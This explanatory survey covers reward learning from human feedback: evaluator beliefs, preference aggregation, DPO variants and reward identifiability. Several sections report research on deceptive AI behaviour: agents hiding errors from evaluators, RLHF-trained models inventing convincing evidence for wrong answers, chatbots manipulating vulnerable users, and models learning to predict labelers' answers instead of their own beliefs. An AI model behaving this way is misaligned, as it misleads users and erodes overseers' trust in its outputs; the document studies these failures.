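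In four simulated settings, Lang and colleagues compared the usual formula with one that included the evaluator's beliefs.

| What the evaluator believes about a silent log | Usual formula | Formula with beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that it hides a failure | Agent hides errors | Agent hides errors |
| 90% chance that it hides a failure | Agent tries to install, though skipping is best | Agent skips it (best) |
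| 90% chance that the installation succeeded | Agent skips the installation | Agent installs with the short log (best) |
| 10% chance that the installation succeeded | Agent installs with the long log | Agent installs with the short log (best) |

The top two rows come from the example with hidden errors. The feedback in that example leaves some ambiguity about the returns, so Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. In the other example, the feedback fully determines the returns. Lang and colleagues also describe a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs would.

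Sometimes the learner also has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's intentions. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the resulting error in the learned reward. More comparisons from people shrink one part of the bound, but not another part that depends on how accurate the learner's model of the situation is.

### Modeling beliefs about features

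No developer could write down the probability an evaluator gives to every possible trajectory, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. A *human belief model* has four parts:

- a list of features
- how strongly each feature is present in each trajectory
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, given what they saw
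- which rewards for the features the learner considers possible

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by the reward for that feature. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but it uses the strengths the evaluator believes the trajectory has. For simplicity, Lang and Forré mostly assume people can give these ratings as numbers.

The ambiguity disappears if any two sets of feature rewards that produce the same ratings also produce the same returns. This is guaranteed when the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough that every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of them.

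The evaluator's beliefs don't all have to be correct. Suppose an evaluator rates a program 3 because it is valid, but misses a security hole in it. If they never notice a security hole in any program, their ratings are compatible with a reward function that assigns positive reward to security holes. But if they notice a hole in another program that otherwise seems the same to them, and rate it −7, a hole must be worth −10. A learner that can detect the hole in the first program then scores that program −7 too, using the evaluator's own values to correct their rating. The learner can therefore infer people's values even if they often miss a problem, provided they sometimes notice it and the learner knows when they did.

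The learner still needs to know which features people use and what they believe. Lang and Forré relax this strong requirement with the idea of *covering*. A substitute model covers the true one if, for every set of feature rewards the true model allows, the substitute allows one that gives the same ratings and the same returns. If the substitute also has no ambiguity, fitting it to the ratings recovers the correct returns, even if its features differ from the ones people use.

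Making the substitute more flexible helps it cover the true model but can bring the ambiguity back. In one example, a hand presses a button on a 2 × 2 grid, and the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation. A substitute that treats each orientation separately works if it allows only rewards that ignore orientation, but the ambiguity returns without that restriction.

Lang and Forré propose building a substitute in practice by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. The developer would fit a reward to the representations of what the evaluator saw, then apply it to the representations of the full trajectory. If the evaluator's only limitation is missing information, the same AI model can process both the evaluator's observations and the full trajectory, but the developer must not show it the full trajectory while fitting the reward.

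If the evaluator also fails to understand what they see, the AI model has to imitate their blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt may change what the model writes without changing its internal representations. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

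### Do human raters reward looking correct?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes language models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

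After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The table shows how often people's judgments were wrong, and how often they accepted an output when the models before and after training were both wrong.

| Task and training reward | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
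| Stories, reward learned from judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

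Later work casts doubt on the cause of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward answers for being plausible but not for being correct. The model in training saw such a short extract that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. In their run of the original setup, accuracy fell slightly during training while the learned reward rose. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

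They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the human study. The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But those measurements show what happens when the reward model has no access to what makes an answer correct, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The programming result may be more robust, although about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

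Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found the same with simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that such training makes models indifferent to truth in general, which also leads to vague wording and true but misleading statements.

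### Letting evaluators see the outcome

Developers can also change what evaluators know before they give feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so raising false hopes earns no extra reward.

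A language model played the evaluator during training, but 200 people tested the results. They had to buy a product that met a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
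|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average worth of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though it led to much better decisions. The method suits shopping because a single fact determines whether the purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long time.

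Asking the AI what it did would be simpler, but feedback also shapes its answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. It could learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, predicting the engineer earns more reward, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable AI trained this way will do that. Even if every label is correct, both strategies earn full reward during training and give different answers only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The proof covers training that selects an AI only by its behavior, so it doesn't rule out methods that also examine the AI's internal representations.

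## Fitting one model to people who disagree

Two engineers who can see every bug in a program may still disagree about whether a short, dense version is better than a long, clear one. Developers of language models collect judgments from many people who disagree in this way, and most fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to all the judgments. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's answers. Those preferences may not match any real rater's, or the raters' average.

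### What a single reward assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one score that holds for everybody, so the scores put all the answers in a consistent order. It also assumes that the chance of someone choosing against that order depends only on the difference in score. These assumptions imply a condition that a developer can check. If L(A, B) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater drawn from the pool prefers A to B, then for any three answers

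L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

For example, if 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the condition requires that 69% prefer A to C. If 90% prefer A to C instead, the pool breaks the condition, even though its majorities rank the three options consistently. A cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, also breaks it.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, with this score for each answer:

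score = τ × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Here τ is a constant that the developer chooses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that two things can keep DPO from predicting people's choices as well as possible, even with unlimited data. The network may be too small to represent the best scores, or the preferences may break the three-answer condition. A larger network fixes only the first problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix it* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026) studies this problem when people follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

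Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the condition fails, fitting produces the closest Bradley–Terry model. Each pair of answers counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the developer's choice of pairs affects the scores.

A good fit doesn't prove a shared reward either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the data always fit Bradley–Terry if the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. If a developer paired a strong model's answers with a weak model's and labeled the strong model's as preferred, the scores would describe the two models rather than anyone's preferences.

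### A majority that cares less

Suppose 60% of raters favor answer X by 2 and 40% favor answer Y by 4, and everyone follows the Boltzmann model at β = 1. The first group picks X 88.1% of the time and the second group picks it 1.8% of the time, so the pooled vote for X is

0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6%

The fitted model scores X higher than Y by ln(0.536 / 0.464), or 0.14, but the average reward favors Y by 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

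The discrepancy arises because the formula flattens out at large differences. Someone who favors Y by 4 can't vote for it much more often than someone who favors it by 2. Even if the second group favored Y by 40, the pooled vote for X would still be 52.8%. At small differences the formula is nearly a straight line, and the problem disappears. If the two groups favored their answers by 0.2 and 0.4, the vote for X would be 49.0% and the model would correctly rank Y first.

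Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how this could hurt people. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

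Calling the pooled result a mistake requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which can't be done from votes alone. If the second group were simply more careful raters, with a β of 2 and a preference of 2, their votes would be the same, but the average reward would favor X by 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

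### Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted scores follow a known voting rule. An answer's *Borda count* is its average chance of beating another answer drawn from the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the pairs are drawn uniformly, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by Borda count. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each answer a,

Σ P(a over b) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(a) − score(b))))

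where both sums run over the other answers b. The left side is the answer's total win rate in the data. The right side increases with score(a), so a higher win rate means a higher score. (The proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows how strange the results can be. Two equally large groups value three answers as follows:

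| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average win rate | 53.6% | 51.1% | 45.2% |

B has the highest average reward and beats both of the others head to head, winning 50.2% of the time against A and 52.0% against C. But A beats C more often than B does, 57.5% of the time, so the fitted model ranks A first. If C appears rarely enough, the model ranks B first instead. Shirali and colleagues calculate that this happens when C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but not when it makes up 4%. More votes on the same mix of pairs wouldn't correct the ranking.

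Borda count also lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences. If group 2 always voted for C over A, instead of 73% of the time, C would come first even though it has the lowest average reward. Group 2 would gain, since its members value C at 4 and A at 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches the average when people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and have the same reasonably shaped distribution for each answer. These conditions fit random lapses better than lasting differences in taste, which usually affect some answers more than others.

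Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated the possible responses as competing answers. Changing how often each response appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top response in 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting 23% of the sampling from some responses to others was enough. The researchers inferred the rewards from how political groups answered, assuming that everyone in a group had the same reward, so the figures describe a model built on real opinions, not observed comparisons of chatbot answers.

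### Telling disagreement from noise

People who rate chatbot answers disagree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labelers who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure doesn't separate lasting disagreement from careless rating.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot show this. The votes show which way the pool leans on a question and by how much, but many different causes can produce the same lean. The table applies their model to three causes of an even split and to the X and Y example.

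| What lies behind the vote | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer X and half always prefer Y | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% favor X by 2 and 40% favor Y by 4 | 49.7% | 14.0% | 0% |

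Asking the same rater twice separates the second row from the first, and a "no preference" button separates the third from the first. Lasting disagreement is measured by how much more often two different raters disagree than one rater gives two different answers to the same question. This difference equals half the variance between raters' average answers, counting X as +1 and Y as −1. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both the repeated question and the button to choose reliably between averaging out noise, personalizing the system and asking for more information. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the rater's type is fixed, so raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

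Repeating a question reveals that different types of rater exist, but not what each type wants across many answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that even data from infinitely many raters may not reveal what each type wants if each rater makes only one choice between two answers. The proof uses two equally common types with exactly opposite tastes. If half the raters like long answers as much as the other half like short ones, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

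A choice among three answers can reveal the difference. Suppose long, medium and short answers are worth 3, 0 and −3 to half the raters, and −3, 0 and 3 to the others. Each type picks the medium answer only 4.7% of the time, whereas raters who didn't care about length would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which says that one choice among at least three options from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that:

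- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features
- the features vary enough across the options
- the options that people see don't depend on their tastes
- very strong tastes are rare enough

Many varied two-way choices from each rater would also work, but each rater would have to make at least as many choices as the reward model has features. That is impractical when a model has thousands of features.

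### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 that needs no information about raters. Their *distributional* reward models give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each answer a has a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the probability of a vote is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

One version is Thurstone's normal-noise model with a separate spread for each answer. The other assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the model's input, such as who was rating, affects how people judge the answer.

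They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model had no information about which question a rater had answered. The researchers then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

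| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

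The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score. All the benefit came from this caution, since without it both distributional models gave harmful answers the higher score more often than the standard model did. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

The distributional models also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers. With the mean-and-spread version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for both together. The lower share for the combined data was a correct sign that it mixed two questions. With the fixed-score version, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. Because the two versions ranked the datasets in the same order but gave different shares, the measure is more useful for comparing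 datasets than for estimating how much raters disagree.

Shirali and colleagues later explained why by proving that no estimator of the usual kind can reliably recover from anonymous comparisons how much people differ in their reward for one answer over another. A distributional model produces an estimate only because it assumes a shape for the spread and treats the two answers' scores as independent. Researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a version of DPO from the same year that averages its predictions over a learned distribution of how sensitive people are to differences between answers.

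### What the alternatives give up

Some of the models in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) give each annotator a separate β. This allows for differences in reliability but still assumes one shared reward. Other approaches depart further from the standard model, and the table shows which answer each would favor in the X and Y example.

| Approach | Favors | What it gives up |
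|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward, or DPO | X | Cycles, and most of the difference between strong and very strong preferences |
| Squared loss (IPO) | X | Even more of that difference |
| Nash learning | X | A score for each answer |
| Mixture of rater types | X for one group, Y for the other | One policy for everyone |
| Learning only from unanimous panels | Y | Almost all of the data |

*Identity preference optimization* (IPO) replaces the Bradley–Terry loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that DPO tends to overfit when one answer always wins, because widening the gap in scores always lowers its loss. IPO instead penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1. If a share p of raters prefers X, the best gap is 2p − 1, which is 0.07 in the example. This keeps scores from growing without limit, but Shirali and colleagues point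 out that IPO still optimizes for a high Borda count. *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO) learns from separate labels of "good" and "bad" instead of comparisons, so raters never say which of two good answers is better.

Nash learning drops the assumption that preferences form a consistent order. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Suppose the raters fall into three equal groups with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each answer beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split between any two. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time, which no policy can beat on average. It still ignores how strongly raters prefer an answer, so if the only answers are X and Y and most raters prefer X,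 it always picks X.

Gölz and colleagues compare these methods by *distortion*, the best possible average utility divided by the average a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

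At β = 5 this bound is 2.5, so in the worst case every method loses about 60% of the achievable average. More reliable raters make the bound worse, because people's occasional mistakes reveal how strongly they feel. Nash learning matches this bound for large β, while the distortion of a single Bradley–Terry reward is at least about twice as high. The gap widens when training has to keep the model close to its original version, as it usually does. The distortion of the single reward can then grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

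Mixture methods keep Bradley–Terry but give each type of rater its own reward or policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to an election with several winners instead of one. The version by Chidambaram and colleagues estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, then trains one language model per type with each rater's answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

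They tested it on simulated raters who each made one choice. Each rater had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. The table shows how often the best model for each personality correctly predicted that personality's preferences.

| Method | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Mixture, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
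| Mixture, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped slightly with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap with models trained with the types known remained. On simulated raters from four countries, who each answered 32 questions, the mixture was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. A developer also has to work out which type a new user belongs to, or merge the models back into one. Chidambaram and colleagues propose merging them in a way that limits the loss to the worst-off group.

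Shirali and colleagues found a way to learn the average reward without separate models. It requires a panel with one rater of each type and uses only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. In the X and Y example, the panel would have three people who favor X and two who favor Y. The odds that they all pick X rather than all pick Y are the product of their individual odds, so the strengths of preference add up:

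3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2

Unanimous panels therefore choose Y, the option with the higher average reward, 7.4 times as often as X. But only about one panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which a panel disagrees. The method also depends on people voting against their own preferences at exactly the rate the Boltzmann formula gives. Such votes are rare, so a few random clicks could outnumber them.

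A less demanding correction uses pairs of judgments by the same person to estimate how much raters differ from one another. It is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved DPO's policy closer to the best one.

### Is the right order enough?

One defense of the standard model is that a reward model only has to put the better answer first, even if its probabilities are wrong. Wills and colleagues give a bound for DPO that partly supports this. If a model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by e, its rate of agreement with raters' judgments is at most √(2e) below that of the best possible predictor. An excess of 0.005 therefore lowers agreement by at most 10 percentage points.

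This bound protects the majority's ranking. In the X and Y example, the fitted model predicts the pooled vote perfectly and ranks X first, so it passes this test even if the 40% have far more at stake. When majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them.

Training also uses the size of the score differences. The usual procedure penalizes the language model for departing from its original version. Its best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

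original probability × exp(score / w)

where w is the weight of the penalty. If the original model gave X and Y equally often and w is 0.1, the score difference of 0.14 makes the trained model choose X 81% of the time, although only 53.6% of the votes were for X. With no penalty, it always chooses X.

The original model's answer frequencies can also outweigh the scores. If it gave Y nine times as often as X, the trained model would still choose Y 68% of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss can fall while the model still favors the answer people like less, because DPO rewards improvement over the original model.

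## Checking what unlimited data could settle

Even if a learner had the correct likelihood model and could watch one person forever, in every situation, several reward functions would still fit everything the person did. How much this matters depends on where the AI will use the reward it infers. If the learner also doesn't know how the person plans, the ambiguity is far worse, and observing more behavior can't remove it.

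### Three changes that behavior can't reveal

The simplest change is *rescaling*, such as doubling every reward. The learner can't detect it from choices if β is unknown. Rescaling keeps the ranking of policies, so it does harm only when the learner compares the size of this person's rewards with something else, such as another person's rewards.

*Potential shaping* moves reward from one moment to another. A person enters a cold room and can switch on a heater. Walking over to press the switch costs them 1, the warm hour that follows is worth 3, and staying cold is worth 0. Pressing is worth 2 overall, so at β = 1 they press 88% of the time. Someone who enjoys pressing switches, at a reward of 2, and doesn't care about warmth would also press 88% of the time. In general, a learner can give each state any number Φ, called its potential, and change the rewards to

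r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the example, Φ is 3 for the warm room and 0 elsewhere, and nothing is discounted. The person gains an extra 3 on entering the warm room and loses it again during the warm hour. Under the causal-entropy model, the new value of an action, averaged over next states, is

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

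Every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change.

*Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing the average. The lottery ticket that wins 10 with a 1% chance and otherwise loses 1 has an average reward of −0.89. If winning were worth 109 and losing −2, the average would be the same, and a person who knew the odds would buy the ticket just as often.

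### What each kind of behavior leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes each standard model allows. The table assumes that the model is correct and that the learner knows the person's whole policy.

| What the learner sees | What stays open | What it settles in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices, with every tie visible | Any change that leaves the same actions best | Which policies are best |
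| Optimal choices, with ties hidden | Also whether untaken actions were equally good | That the person's own policy is among the best |
| Boltzmann choices, β known | Shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Causal-entropy choices, noise level known | Shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |

An optimal person who always takes espresso never shows whether they prefer instant coffee to tea, but a noisy person's mistakes reveal that preference. If the learner doesn't know β, the scale of the reward also can't be determined in the last two rows, but this doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

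Economists reached the same result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity when rewards depend on the current state and action. Cao and colleagues stated the corresponding result for causal-entropy behavior in 2021. Redistribution adds ambiguity only when rewards can also depend on what happens next.

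A learner doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity if the environment stays the same. It can estimate how often the person takes each action and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. In the cold room, pressing then has a reward of −0.13 and doing nothing has −2.13, a difference of 2, as before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward. The learner needs to recover the exact reward only if the environment or the discount factor changes, or if somebody wants to interpret the reward as what the person values.

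### Why a new environment is different

An AI often acts in an environment that differs from the one where it learned. A robot whose body differs from the person's is already in a different environment in this sense, because the same command has different effects.

If the chance of winning the lottery rises from 1% to 2%, the ticket is worth −0.78 under the true reward, so an assistant should still decline it. Under the redistributed reward the ticket is worth 0.22, so an assistant using that reward would buy it. A reward of 9,910 for winning and −101 for losing also averages −0.89 at the original odds, but it favors buying even if the chance rises only to 1.01%.

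Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for all three standard models. If the new environment's rules differ from the old ones in even one state, a reward that fits all the old behavior can be as far from the true reward as their measure of distance allows. The theorem concerns what the data guarantee. A sensible prior would give little weight to the possibility that somebody values a small prize at 9,910, but that protection comes from the prior, and more observations of the same lottery don't add to it.

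Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any rules if the reward function depends on the next state, as in the formula above. If it depends only on the state and action, the shaped reward includes an average over what happened next under the original rules. Suppose somebody disconnects the heater. Pressing the switch now has no effect and a true reward of −1, so a robot should leave it alone, but a robot that learned "pressing is worth 2" presses it anyway. A reward function that depends on the next state gives the right answer here only if the learner knows the reward for pressing the switch and staying cold. That never happened in the original room, so redistribution lets the reward for it be anything.

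Changing the discount factor also causes problems. Suppose the person discounts by 0.9 per step, and shaping gives a bus station a potential of 10. Arriving at the station then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the time of arrival, so the two cancel. An assistant that uses a discount factor of 0.8 counts the later loss as 8, so it gains 1 by passing through the station and may make a detour to do so. At 0.95 it loses 0.5 and may avoid the station. With a larger potential, a smaller change in the discount factor has the same effect.

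### Anchor actions and second environments

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward for one *anchor action* in every state. Kang sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. The ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their Q values.
2. The known reward for the anchor action fixes the level of the Q values in each state.
3. Subtracting the value of what follows from each Q leaves the reward for the action itself.

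In the cold room, the anchor action is to do nothing, which has a reward of 0. The choice probabilities then imply that pressing the switch has a Q-value of 2. In the warm room, sitting is the only available action, so the developer has to declare what it is worth. If they declare 3, the inferred reward for pressing is −1, which is correct. If they declare 0, the inferred reward is 2, and the learner wrongly concludes that the person likes pressing the switch.

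Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behavior the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". These descriptions are compatible because a model with a wrong anchor still fits the behavior perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the original data. An anchor is safest when the situation supplies one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which readers of serialized fiction could always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows a looser anchor that fixes the average reward over several actions. A hospital could set that average from recorded outcomes under standard care.

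Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn the split between reward and potential. In a 2018 experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A reward learned by a standard imitation method failed completely, while one from a method that modeled the potential separately let the robot learn to crawl. Kang's analysis shows that the guarantee behind that method requires a reward that depends only on the state, actions with deterministic outcomes, demonstrations that cover a suitably connected set of states, and training that converges exactly. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

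Watching the person in a second environment can replace the anchor. If the person knows that the heater is disconnected, they press the switch 27% of the time. The log-odds of pressing are −1 in that room and 2 in the room with a working heater, so pressing itself must be worth −1 and warmth must be worth 3. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their rules differ enough. Some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward that fits the observed behavior, so full recovery isn't always necessary.

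The calculation gives the wrong answer if the person doesn't know about the disconnected heater. They then press 88% of the time in both rooms, and a learner that assumes they know infers that pressing is worth 2 and warmth is worth nothing.

### When the reward is known but the beliefs aren't

Observers who know what an agent is trying to achieve may still not be able to predict its future behavior if they don't know its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI that maximizes a measured score and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. Observers see all its decisions and their results in that environment, and try to predict what it will do in others.

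In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how often each one leads to every combination of recovery and high or low blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier observations. In one, the second treatment raises the new patients' recovery rate by 60 percentage points, so an AI with that model prescribes it. In the other, the second treatment lowers their recovery rate by 40 points, so an AI with that model prescribes the first.

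The observations narrow the possible range of the difference from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in several related environments tightens such bounds. They also prove that if the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, without learning what, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision.

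These results are about AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI that watches people. Such an AI could know a person's reward function exactly and still fail to predict what that person will do in a new setting, because it doesn't know what they think causes what.

### When the planner is unknown too

So far, the learner has been given the person's planner, the rule that turns rewards into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their learner is given the person's entire policy, so further observation would add no information. It has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner.

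Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Suppose someone chooses salad when ordering the evening before but takes cake when they see it at the counter. Most people would say that this person prefers salad and gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* planner-reward pairs that fit any behavior equally well, and a fourth that reverses the sensible explanation.

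| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pursues the reward but gives in to visible cake | Salad is worth more |
| Indifferent | Follows a fixed script whatever the reward | Everything is worth 0 |
| Greedy | Takes whatever pays most right now | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy | Takes whatever pays least right now | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
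| Reversed | Acts as the sensible planner would on the opposite reward | Cake is worth more |

An assistant that believed the greedy pair would give the person cake at the counter and salad in advance, while one that believed the anti-greedy pair would try to prevent every choice the person makes.

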